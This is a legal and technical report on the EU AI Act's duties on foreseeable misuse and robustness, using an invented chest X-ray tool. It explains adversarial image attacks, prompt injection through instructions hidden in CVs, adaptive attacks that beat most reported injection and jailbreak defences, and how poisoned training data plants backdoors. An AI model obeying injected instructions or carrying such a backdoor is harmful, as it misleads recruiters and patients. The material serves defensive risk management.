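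The wide reading, which requires measures against misuse in every case, fits Article 9(5) best, because in the European Commission's consolidated text that paragraph covers the risks "identified and evaluated" under all the steps. A defender of the narrow reading could reply that a risk must be both identified and evaluated, and that only step (a) contains the word "identification". But step (d) does not mention step (c) either, so on the narrow reading a provider could learn from hospitals that a misuse was killing patients, evaluate the risk and leave the product as it was.

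The gap appears to result from combining two drafts, although no published explanation confirms this. In the 2021 proposal, step (a) covered the foreseeable risks "associated with each high-risk AI system", with no restriction to intended use. According to Schuett, the French and Czech presidencies of the Council then proposed deleting step (b) and limiting step (a) to risks in view of the intended purpose. The final text keeps step (b) but also ties step (a) to the intended purpose.

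The Act's purpose also suggests that providers must address foreseeable misuse. Under recital 65, the risk-management process should ensure that the provider implements mitigation measures in light of both the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Articles 13 and 14 also require the instructions for use and human oversight to deal with risks under foreseeable misuse. Both duties were already in the 2021 proposal. It would be strange if the person overseeing a system had to prevent harm from misuse while its designer could ignore that misuse. In *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann likewise interprets the Act as requiring providers to anticipate such misuse and apply state-of-the-art measures.

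The Act is less clear about how much the provider must spend on those measures. Fraser and Bello y Villarino criticised the proposal's requirement to reduce risks "as far as possible" because it left no room for considering cost. They reported that when the Commission insisted on the same standard for medical devices, some consultants advised clients to keep their cost-benefit analyses in a separate document. The final Article 9(5) instead says "as far as technically feasible", and Article 9(3) limits the whole article to risks that the provider can "reasonably" reduce, which leaves room for considering cost.

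Under Recital 65, measures against foreseeable misuse should not require specific additional training "for the high-risk AI system", though providers are encouraged to consider it. This seems to refer to training the model, not the staff. If so, a provider can usually meet its duty by changing the interface, the access rights or the output. But a recital cannot override an article, so Recital 65 would be little help to a provider if retraining were the only feasible way to make the risk acceptable.

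### When a foreseeable use counts as intended

The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026. Under these guidelines, misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. However, if a provider's sales material, terms and documentation present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service does not help if the provider's advertising promotes it.

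This matters most for general-purpose assistants. The law firm DLA Piper's commentary, *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), starts from the view that a customer who chooses a high-risk use defines the system's purpose and may become its provider under Article 25. But it describes the Commission's position as effectively a presumption against broadly marketed products, and says that rebutting it may be hard. An employer might, for instance, use an office assistant to rank job applicants. If the developer advertised the assistant for recruitment, it is the provider of a high-risk system and has all the duties of Article 9. If it clearly and consistently excluded recruitment, Article 9 may not require it to consider this use, because only providers of high-risk systems have to look for misuse.

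The X-ray tool is high-risk in any case, but the boundary between intended use and misuse affects what its provider must test. Article 9(6) requires the tool to perform consistently for its intended purpose. If the provider advertises in its brochure that radiologists will have fewer images to read, ruling out a collapsed lung is arguably an intended use, and the provider must show that the tool is good enough for it.

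Foreseeability helps to define misuse, but in the draft guidelines it also helps to turn a use into an intended one. A provider that records a likely misuse could therefore fear that an authority will cite the record as evidence that it intended the use. The safest response is to record the misuse anyway and to state the same limits on use in the manual, the contract and the advertising.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the Act's meaning. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, the consultation closed on 23 July after an extension, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. It had not published one by early December.

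### Careless users, determined users and attackers

A provider needs to know which article covers which person, because the duties differ.

| Person | Example | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Careless user | A radiologist barely looks at unflagged images | Article 9(2)(b), and Article 14 on human oversight |
| User who works around a limit | A department mutes the alarm for images that have waited an hour | Article 9(2)(b) |
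| Insider who means harm | A technician alters images to discredit a colleague | Article 9(2)(b) if foreseeable; Article 15(5) only if "unauthorised third parties" includes staff who abuse their access |
| Person whom the system assesses | An applicant hides instructions to the software in a CV (prompt injection) | Probably Article 15(5); Article 9(2)(b) if submitting a CV counts as "use" |
| Outside attacker | An intruder alters images on the hospital's network | Article 15(5) |

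Misuse can be intentional, so the Article 9 analysis covers a department that mutes the alarm as well as a careless radiologist. The two call for different measures, because a warning may help someone who has forgotten a rule but won't stop a department that has decided to break it.

The conduct of the insider and the job applicant could count as either misuse or an attack. If it is misuse, Article 9(5) requires the provider to reduce the risk through design as far as technically feasible. If it is an attack, Article 15(5) requires technical solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Read literally, these rules could hold a provider to a stricter standard for a disgruntled technician than for a professional criminal. The difference narrows if the provider assesses attacks within its Article 9 process, as the engineering guide by aai-institute recommends, because the residual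 risk must then be acceptable whoever causes it.

In practice, a provider needs only one list of misuse cases. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) defines a "misuse case" as any way in which an adversary or an intended user could misuse a system, on purpose or by accident. It lets teams separate accidental from malicious cases, provided they consider both. The provider can mark each entry with the article that applies and pass the entries that involve an adversary to its security specialists. If it is unclear which article applies, the entry should be marked with both, since omitting a case is worse than misclassifying it.

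### Drivers who trusted Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot is a well-documented case of foreseeable misuse, although cars fall largely outside the Act's direct rules because the EU regulates them through its vehicle approval system. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Autopilot in 2021 after Teslas had hit stationary emergency vehicles, and closed it in April 2024.

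NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on. It set aside 489 for reasons such as insufficient data or another driver being at fault. The other 467 consisted of 211 frontal collisions that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or soften, 111 crashes in which the car left the road after the driver inadvertently switched off the automatic steering, and 145 in which the car left a road with poor grip. The agency could estimate when the hazard came into view for 109 of the frontal collisions, and in 59 of these the hazard was visible at least five seconds before impact. Foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes.

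Tesla's manual told drivers to stay attentive. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on driver attention were too weak for the freedom it gave drivers, and criticised its name for suggesting that the driver was not in control. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add more warnings through a software update. When NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened another into whether the update was adequate, partly because crashes had continued and drivers could reverse some of the changes. The case supports the order of measures in Article 9(5), under which a provider may not rely on instructions where it could feasibly change the design.

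The figures are not enough to determine how often drivers misused Autopilot, or whether it caused more crashes than it prevented. The 956 crashes are not a random sample, and Tesla mostly received data from crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices. NHTSA estimates that airbags deploy in only about 18% of police-reported crashes.

### Radiologists who followed wrong advice

The misuse most relevant to the X-ray tool is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. It is subtler because the radiologist still does the job, but less independently. Article 14(4)(b) names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of it, so the legislators evidently expected it in ordinary use. A provider should therefore list it under step (a) as well as step (b), which also avoids the argument over step (d).

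Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions for the first 10 images were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 45%.

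Bernstein and colleagues (2023) tested six radiologists on finding lung cancer in chest X-rays, a task closer to that of the invented tool. Without AI, the radiologists missed about 3% of the cancers. When the AI wrongly called the same images normal, they missed between 21% and 33%, depending on how the researchers displayed the AI's result and whether they said it would stay on file. The study was a small pilot, but it measured how often radiologists also miss a cancer that the tool has missed, which is what the provider of a sorting tool most needs to know.

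Explanations and training seem to be weak remedies. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster and colleagues gave AI advice on chest X-rays to 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. When the advice was wrong, physicians who saw the suspicious area highlighted were right 24% of the time, compared with 26% for those who got only a general account of how the AI worked. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Those who received some deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for those who received only correct ones.

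All four experiments took place outside routine care, and at least in the mammography study the AI was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Results in routine care can be much better. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists in MASAI, a Swedish screening trial with about 106,000 women, found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support, compared with 5.0 with the usual double reading. These findings are compatible, because an AI system that is usually right can improve overall results while making its own mistakes harder to catch.

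The reader experiments are relevant to estimating P2, the probability that a wrong output leads to harm. A provider that assumes radiologists will catch the tool's misses at their normal rate will underestimate P2.

### Listing the misuse of the X-ray tool

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 9 into a checklist that requires the provider to list the foreseeable misuse scenarios and state its methods and evidence for analysing risks. The provider still has to come up with the scenarios. One way is to write the intended purpose as a single sentence and change one part of it at a time.

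For the invented tool, the sentence might be: "The tool reorders adult chest X-rays from approved scanners so that a radiologist, who reads every image, sees suspected collapsed lungs sooner." Each change to this sentence gives a candidate misuse, and the provider keeps the candidates for which it can name a motive or circumstance that would lead somebody to misuse the tool that way.

| Part changed | Misuse | Why it is predictable | Design measure |
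|---|---|---|---|
| Every image is read | Hospital treats unflagged images as clear | Saves reading time | Give no "normal" result; keep each image open until a radiologist signs a report |
| Radiologist | Emergency doctor uses the flag to decide on treatment | No radiologist on duty at night | Show flags only in the radiologist's queue |
| Adult | Staff run the tool on infants | No other tool available | Reject images by the patient's recorded age |
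| Approved scanners | Staff upload a phone photo of a screen | File transfer has failed | Accept files only from registered scanners |
| Reorders | Reporting software reads a missing flag as a negative finding | Easy to connect | Do not export scores to other systems |

The provider can then check the list against incident databases, customers' questions to the sales team and observations from pilot hospitals. Customers' questions are especially useful because they can reveal misuses that customers are considering, such as when a hospital asks whether it can skip the unflagged images.

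The first row deserves numbers. In the original estimate, the tool misses 100 patients a year, and 5% of them come to serious harm because a radiologist reads their image late. If a hospital never reads the image, the share will be much higher, say 40%. Let *s* be the share of the tool's images that go through hospitals which use it to rule the condition out, and assume that misses are spread evenly. The expected number of serious harms a year is then

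100 × [0.05 × (1 − *s*) + 0.40 × *s*] = 5 + 35*s*.

If a tenth of the images go through such hospitals, the total rises from 5 to 8.5 serious harms a year. The provider can hardly know *s* before release, but it can calculate the highest value it could accept. If it has decided to accept at most 6 serious harms a year, *s* must stay below 1/35, or about 3%. A few hospitals could together exceed that, so a sentence in the manual is not enough, and the provider should make the tool keep every image open until a radiologist has signed the report. Some radiologists will sign without looking properly, and the provider can try to detect this after release by checking how long unflagged images stay on the screen.

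## How can manipulated inputs be tested for and limited?

Even if every radiologist uses the invented X-ray tool as its provider intended, an intruder on the hospital's network can alter an image so that the tool misses a collapsed lung. The altered image is an adversarial example, one of the five items listed in Article 15(5). A provider can make these attacks harder and limit the damage they do, but some defences make a model perform worse on unaltered inputs.

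### Why a tiny change can overturn a result

Even a very simple model has the weakness. A linear model multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds up the products, and flags the image if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose an X-ray has 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Some weights are positive and others negative, and their average absolute value is 0.01. The X-ray scores 0.8 above the threshold, so the model flags it.

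An attacker who knows the weights can subtract 0.01 from the brightness of every pixel with a positive weight and add 0.01 to the brightness of every pixel with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by 0.0001 on average, so 10,000 changes lower it by 1. The score is now 0.2 below the threshold, and the model no longer flags the image. On the usual scale of 256 grey levels, no pixel has changed by more than three levels, which a radiologist would probably not notice.

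Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score, because most of the changes cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01, random changes of 0.01 per pixel typically shift the score by about 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. A model can therefore do well on noisy test images and still fail against an attacker who chooses the noise.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed this explanation in 2015 for deep neural networks, which often behave almost linearly when the input changes slightly, even though they are not linear overall. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, point to a further cause: a network may rely on features of an X-ray that clinicians do not use, so an attacker can change those features without changing a clinician's diagnosis.

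### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

Nobody can test a system against attackers in general. Testers need a threat model, which is a stated assumption about the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities. For image models, researchers usually write the attacker's problem as

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here x is the original image, y the right answer, f the model and δ the attacker's change to the image. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the right answer, and ε is the largest change allowed. Under the most common limit, written ℓ∞, no pixel may change by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 limit, the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed ε. The attack on the linear model has an ℓ∞ size of 0.01 and an ℓ2 size of 0.01 × √10,000 = 1.

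How hard it is to find a manipulated input that works depends on what the attacker knows. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels of knowledge in *The Attacker Moves Second*. An attacker with full knowledge has the model's parameters and can calculate how the output responds to each part of the input. An attacker with partial knowledge can submit inputs and see the model's scores, which is enough to estimate which changes help. An attacker who sees only the final answer has to search by trial and error, and usually needs many more attempts.

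Somebody with no access to the model can develop an attack on a similar one and hope that it carries over. Pal and colleagues cite earlier evidence that attacks carry over between chest X-ray models, although they did not test this for their own attack. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI*, a report by the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, also separates test techniques that require full knowledge of the model from those that require none.

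A provider can easily limit what attackers learn, for instance by not displaying scores and by restricting how many images one account can submit. It should still test against attackers who have full knowledge of the system. An attacker might extract the model from a copy of the software that another hospital bought, and a defence that depends on secrecy would then fail. Nasr and colleagues follow the computer security convention of assuming that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power.

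### Training on attacked images

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training. In ordinary training, the developer adjusts the model's parameters, θ, to make the average loss on the training images as small as possible. In adversarial training, the developer minimises the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

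For each batch of images, the training program searches for the change to each image that raises the loss most. It then adjusts the parameters so that the model does better on the changed images. If the search takes ten steps per image, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

The linear model also helps to explain why this defence can reduce ordinary accuracy. The worst change always shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the model withstands the attack only on images whose margin is larger than that shift. Halving all the weights doesn't help, because it halves the margins too. The model has to rely on fewer pixels with a stronger signal, which means losing many faint signals that together improved its accuracy on ordinary images.

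Developers can save computation by adding a fixed set of attacked images to the training data, but this gives little protection. According to Nasr and colleagues, only training that searches for new attacks as the model changes has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in the search.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) is a public leaderboard of image models defended against manipulated inputs. It reports each model's robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly after a standard set of automated attacks. Its datasets include CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

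| Test images and largest change per pixel | Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 (about 0.03) | Undefended | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Most robust | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 (about 0.016) | Undefended | 76.52% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Most robust | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The best CIFAR-10 model from 2019 has a robust accuracy of 59.53%, and defences had improved a good deal by 2024, the date of the newest models in these tables. But even the most robust model gets about a quarter of the attacked CIFAR-10 images wrong, with only ten classes to choose from. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best robust accuracy is 42.66%.

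The two models in the ImageNet rows are not comparable, because the defended one is a larger and more modern network, so the rows do not show that the defence leaves ordinary accuracy intact. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the defended models on the leaderboard with undefended models of the same or a similar design. Their average loss of ordinary accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points on the easiest CIFAR-10 test to 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, and was 8.5 points on ImageNet. For about half the models, Bunzel had to use a related design as the reference. With exact matches only, the average loss ranged from 4 to 14 points. None of these tests used medical images, so the provider of an X-ray tool would have to measure the loss of accuracy on its own model.

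This loss of accuracy can cause more harm than the defence prevents. Suppose 2,000 patients a year have a collapsed lung, and adversarial training lowers the X-ray tool's sensitivity from 95% to 91%. The tool then misses 80 more patients a year on unaltered images. Suppose the training also cuts the success rate of attacks from 100% to 20%, preventing 80 misses for every 100 patients whose images are attacked. Attackers would have to target about 100 of the 2,000 patients every year before the defence prevented more misses than it caused. A provider that expects fewer attacks should first look for measures that do not reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

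Adversarial training can also make a model less resilient to ordinary problems such as fog. Croce and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 models on images with heavy simulated fog. An undefended model classified 74.4% of the images correctly, while three adversarially trained models classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. The fog result is not typical, because adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of image corruption. Still, a provider that uses it to comply with Article 15(5), which covers attacks, needs to check that the model also meets Article 15(4), which requires resilience to ordinary errors and faults.

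### Smoothing, and a guarantee with a radius

Robust accuracy covers only the attacks used in the test, and a better attack may still succeed. Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee against small changes to the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard form of this guarantee in 2019. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a few of the answers.

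Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability that the model gives the leading answer on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. No change with an ℓ2 size below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the system's answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For pA = 0.9 it gives about 1.28, and for pB = 0.1 about −1.28. With σ = 0.25, the certified radius is therefore 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32.

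This is a small radius for an image of 10,000 pixels. Spread evenly, an ℓ2 change of 0.32 amounts to 0.0032 per pixel, whereas the attack on the linear model had an ℓ2 size of 1. To certify a radius of 1 with the same noise, the model would have to give the leading answer on 99.997% of the noisy copies. The system can only estimate that share by sampling. Even if the model gave the same answer for every copy, the system would need roughly 220,000 copies of a single X-ray to establish that share with 99.9% confidence. Raising σ to 0.78 would also give a radius of 1 with pA = 0.9, but noise that strong would obscure most of the image.

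The guarantee also means only that slight changes to the image won't change the answer, which may still be wrong. If the smoothed model misses a collapsed lung in the original image, it will also miss it in every slightly altered version.

### Attacks that ignore the limit

Adversarial training and smoothing both assume a limit on how much the input is changed, but real attackers can ignore that limit. Pal and colleagues used an image generator to redraw chest X-rays, adjusting the generator's text input until a disease classifier failed. Their method sets no maximum change for any pixel, yet the redrawn images kept the patient's anatomy largely intact.

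The damage was measured with AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random image with the disease higher than a random image without it. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. On atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue, one classifier fell from 0.79 to 0.39. Another classifier's AUROC was 0.756 on unaltered images and 0.745 under a standard attack that limits the change to each pixel, but 0.565 on the redrawn images. A provider that had run only the standard attack would have found almost no weakness.

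An attack of this kind proves little if the redrawing also changes the disease in the picture. A clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the redrawn atelectasis images, but for only 73.8% of the images in a second task with many diseases. For the roughly one quarter of images in that task whose reading changed, the model's new answer may not have been a mistake. The attack also required full knowledge of the classifier, and the classifiers were mediocre even before the attack, with AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.83.

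Physical attacks require no access to the image file, because the attacker changes the object that the camera sees. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports tests of altered road signs on commercial recognition systems in production cars. The researchers drove past the sign ten times in each scenario, and the attack succeeded 97% of the time overall. Success meant that a false sign, such as a 5 km/h limit, appeared on the car's display. The drives took place on one sunny afternoon, and a false sign on the display does not show that the car would brake in response.

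*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested earlier attacks on commercial systems. Some had a 100% success rate against particular functions, but overall rates were much lower than researchers had expected from tests on academic models. One likely reason is that many commercial systems store the locations of signs they have detected. An attacker who wants to hide a sign then presumably has to prevent its detection until the car has passed it. This storage is outside the model, so testing the model alone would have overstated the risk.

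### Checks outside the model

One defence that takes little compute is to clean up every input before the model receives it, such as by blurring or compressing the image. This works poorly against redrawn X-rays. Pal and colleagues' attack had reduced one classifier's AUROC from 0.80 to 0.44 on the task with many diseases. Blurring and compression each raised it to only 0.46, while adversarial training raised it to 0.54. Adversarial training may be able to do better than this, because Pal and colleagues added ready-made attacked images to the training data and did not search for new ones during training.

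Checking where an image came from is a more promising defence against an intruder on the network than checking what it looks like. If the scanner adds a cryptographic signature to each file, the tool can detect any later alteration, however small. The tool should then send the suspect image straight to a radiologist, since an attacker could otherwise delay a patient's diagnosis by damaging the file. A signature does not help if the attacker controls the scanner or alters the object being imaged, such as a road sign.

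A second source of information can catch an attack on the first. For example, a car can compare the speed limit its camera reads with the limit on its map, which a sticker on the sign does not affect. The two sources need to have different weaknesses, so a second model trained on the same X-rays as the first would not be a suitable check.

The clinician's readings were mostly unchanged, which suggests that a human reader has very different weaknesses from a model. But because of automation bias, the reader is a good check only when reading independently of the tool's result. With the X-ray tool, a radiologist who recognises the collapsed lung at once may still be too late, because the altered image waited in the ordinary queue. The alarm for images that have waited longer than an hour limits that delay, whether the cause is an attack, an ordinary error or a new scanner.

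### Instructions hidden in text

Systems built on language models have a further weakness. A language model receives its instructions and the material it has to process as one stream of text, and it may follow instructions it finds in the material. Exploiting this is called prompt injection, as when the job applicant hides instructions in a CV. The applicant needs no mathematics, and the change has no natural size limit because a CV can contain any text.

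A successful injection harms the applicants who lose their places, and it can do more damage if the model can also take actions such as sending emails or changing records.

Developers have proposed many defences, and most did well in the developers' own tests. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested 12 of them with adaptive attackers, who take the defence into account and keep adjusting their attack until it works. Some of the 12 defences address prompt injection, and others address jailbreaks, in which the user persuades a model to break its developer's rules. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

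The failures covered quite different designs:

- Two defences rely on wording. One marks parts of the text so that the model can tell the user's task from outside material, and the other repeats the user's request after the outside material. Known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95%.
- One defence trains the model to resist injections. The success rate rose from 2% with known attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.
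- Four defences use a separate detector to screen the text. Adaptive attacks beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.
- One defence runs the model a second time with a harmless request and compares what it does. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know about the defence, and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants found a successful attack for every task in a selected set, while an automated search found one for 69% of them. A provider that tests only with automated tools will therefore probably miss attacks that people would find.

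These rates don't apply directly to a typical job applicant. The automated attackers could try repeatedly, often with feedback from the system, whereas an applicant usually submits one CV and learns only whether they got an interview. But applicants can practise on a similar model, and once someone publishes a working trick, thousands of others can copy it. The tests date from October 2025, and newer models may resist attacks better. Even so, a provider cannot rely on a test showing that a list of old attacks rarely succeeds.

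The more dependable measures limit what an injection can achieve. A recruitment system could use the language model only to fill in fixed fields, such as qualifications and years of experience, and leave the ranking to a separate program that never receives the CV's text. An applicant could still get a false entry into a field, but a recruiter can check that entry against the CV. The provider can also convert each CV into an image and read the text back from it, which removes writing that people can't see. Detectors are still worth having because Nasr and colleagues found them useful against unsophisticated attempts.

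### The draft standard on AI cybersecurity

The draft European standard prEN 18282, published for comment in May 2026 as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), supports Article 15(5). The provider uses it to describe the system's circumstances, identify its weaknesses and the threats to it, and work out the resulting cybersecurity risks. The provider then chooses measures, tests them and documents the results. The standard does not create a second risk management system beside the one in Article 9. It also covers poisoned data and models, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

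Clause 10.3, on adversarial attacks and model evasion, has a subclause for each of the five kinds of measure that Article 15(5) mentions. For the X-ray tool, they might look like this:

| Kind of measure | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Accept only files with a valid signature from a registered scanner |
| Detect | Raise an alert if radiologists find unusually many missed cases from one scanner |
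| Respond | Put that scanner's images back in order of arrival |
| Resolve | Close the intruder's access and have radiologists re-read the affected images |
| Control | Sound an alarm for any image that has waited longer than an hour |

CEN-CENELEC define a control as a measure that limits, contains or manages the consequences of an attack over time. This meaning is narrower than that of "risk control measure", which covers all five kinds of measure.

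The definition of an adversarial example is too narrow because it requires "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input", without a measure of size. The attack on the linear model meets this definition. The redrawn X-rays meet it only if "small" refers to what a clinician notices, and a visibly altered road sign or a CV with an extra paragraph hardly meets it. Article 15(5) has no such restriction and covers any input designed to make the model make a mistake.

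Other definitions in the draft partly fill the gap. Model evasion covers any attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, whatever the size of the change. Prompt injection has two definitions, one for instructions that the attacker enters directly and one for instructions hidden in documents or other data. Clause 10.3 has evasion in its title, so its measures should extend to large changes. But clause 11.5 is titled only "Adversarial testing", and a note in the draft links adversarial attacks to adversarial examples, so a provider could argue that it has to test only small changes. Testing large changes as well is safer, because the law is wider than the definition.

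Clause 11.5 covers identifying the relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and stating what the attacker is assumed to know. Clause 11.9 covers acceptance criteria. CEN-CENELEC write in the introduction that "it is not possible to eliminate all cybersecurity risks" and that the measures do not guarantee protection against every attack. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure if it justifies the choice in the technical documentation. An attack success rate above zero is therefore not a failure in itself, but the provider has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

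The draft's definition of cybersecurity risk concerns loss or disruption from an incident that affects the AI system, and a note mentions harm to an organisation. Article 9 is about harm to people, so before adding the result to an Article 9 risk file, the provider also has to trace how each attack could injure a patient, from the altered image to the late reading and the injury.

### What a test result adds to the risk file

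The probability that an attack creates a hazardous situation is the probability that somebody attempts it multiplied by the probability that the attempt succeeds. Testing estimates only the second probability, and only for the kind of attacker the testers imitated.

Suppose testers with full knowledge of the X-ray model attack 400 images of collapsed lungs that the tool normally flags, without changing any pixel by more than 0.01. The tool misses 120 of them, so the attack succeeds 30% of the time. If 5% of missed patients come to serious harm, each attempt has a 0.30 × 0.05 = 1.5% chance of causing serious harm. The 5% may be too low for attacks, because an attacker can choose a night when the queue is long. The yearly risk also depends on the number of attempts, which the provider has to estimate by other means.

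With 400 images, the margin of error on the 30% is about 4.5 percentage points either way. That margin reflects only the choice of images. Somebody may still find a better attack, and testing more images would not make that less likely. The 30% is therefore best treated as a minimum for an attacker with this knowledge and this limit on changes. As Nasr and colleagues point out, failing to break a defence in an evaluation does not prove that it is robust.

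The rate per attempt is also misleading if the attacker can keep trying. An attacker who wants to harm one particular patient may have only one image to work with, but one who just wants to discredit the tool can attack ten. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

The risk file should therefore record the success rate along with the attacker's assumed goal and knowledge, the changes and number of attempts allowed, the attack methods and the model version. If the provider retrains the model, the 30% success rate no longer applies, and the testers have to attack the new version.

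## How can poisoned data or models enter through suppliers, and what can a provider do?

An attacker who has planted a weakness in the model that reads a hospital's X-rays does not need to alter the images on the hospital's network. Most providers buy labels, download models that others have trained and install updates, and somebody could tamper with any of these. Article 15(5) of the AI Act lists two such attacks: data poisoning, which targets the training data, and model poisoning, which targets pre-trained components.

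### Where somebody could tamper

Suppose the provider of the invented X-ray tool downloads a public image model and fine-tunes it, which means training it further for the provider's own task. It uses 200,000 archived X-rays from several hospitals and pays an outside firm to label them. Suppose it also sells an assistant, built on a language model, that looks up treatment guidelines for doctors.

| Stage | What the provider relies on | Who could tamper |
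|---|---|---|
| Collection | Archived X-rays | Hospital staff, or an intruder in an archive |
| Labelling | A label for each image | An employee of the labelling firm |
| Web data | Pictures and text from which a supplier's model learned | Anyone who can publish or edit a web page |
| Pre-trained model | A file of parameters from a public repository | Its developer, an intruder in the developer's account, or an impostor with a similar name |
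| Fine-tuning | Examples or training work from a contractor | The contractor's staff |
| Retrieved documents | Guidelines that the assistant looks up in use | Anyone who can edit the documents it searches |
| Updates | New data, parameters or software | Whoever controls the supplier's release process |

The provider has contracts with the hospitals and the labelling firm, so it can set conditions and check their work. But it has no contact with the people who wrote the web pages a supplier's model was trained on, and it often does not know which pages those were.

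### How a backdoor forms

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. It forms through ordinary training, which adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average error over all examples. Suppose that 200 of the 200,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung but carry a small mark and the label "healthy". The model cannot match these labels by looking at the lung, but it can by learning that the mark means "healthy". No other image has the mark, so this rule causes no errors elsewhere.

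A model that learns to recognise chest drains instead of collapsed lungs has picked up a misleading clue in the same way. With poisoned data, however, an attacker chose the mark and can later add it to any image.

Ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor, because ordinary images lack the mark. The tool would still flag 95% of collapsed lungs. Even if the mark occurred naturally in one image in ten million, a test on 2,000 collapsed lungs would have only a 1 in 5,000 chance of including it. The resulting miss would then be hard to notice among the roughly 100 expected in such a test.

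A backdoor can raise a model's test score. If the provider sets aside a random tenth of the poisoned archive as test data, that tenth will include about 20 of the marked images with their false labels. The model classifies them as healthy, and these answers count as correct because they match the false labels. The provider can avoid this problem by using test images from a separate source, labelled by different people.

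### How much poison an attacker needs

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could cheaply get poisoned data into a large data set, which earlier research on poisoning had not shown. Many image data sets are only lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the pictures. Some of the addresses lapse, and a new owner can then change what users receive. For $60, the researchers could have taken control of 0.01% of either of two data sets with hundreds of millions of images. For $1,000, they could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of ten data sets. Data sets that copy Wikipedia at set times are also vulnerable, because a false edit can remain in the copy after moderators have removed it from the site. At the time, the researchers knew of no real attack on a data set of this size.

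Such percentages suggest that larger data sets are harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the training text. The larger models received proportionally more clean text.

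At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the text. This is plausibly because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to correct what the model has learned about the trigger.

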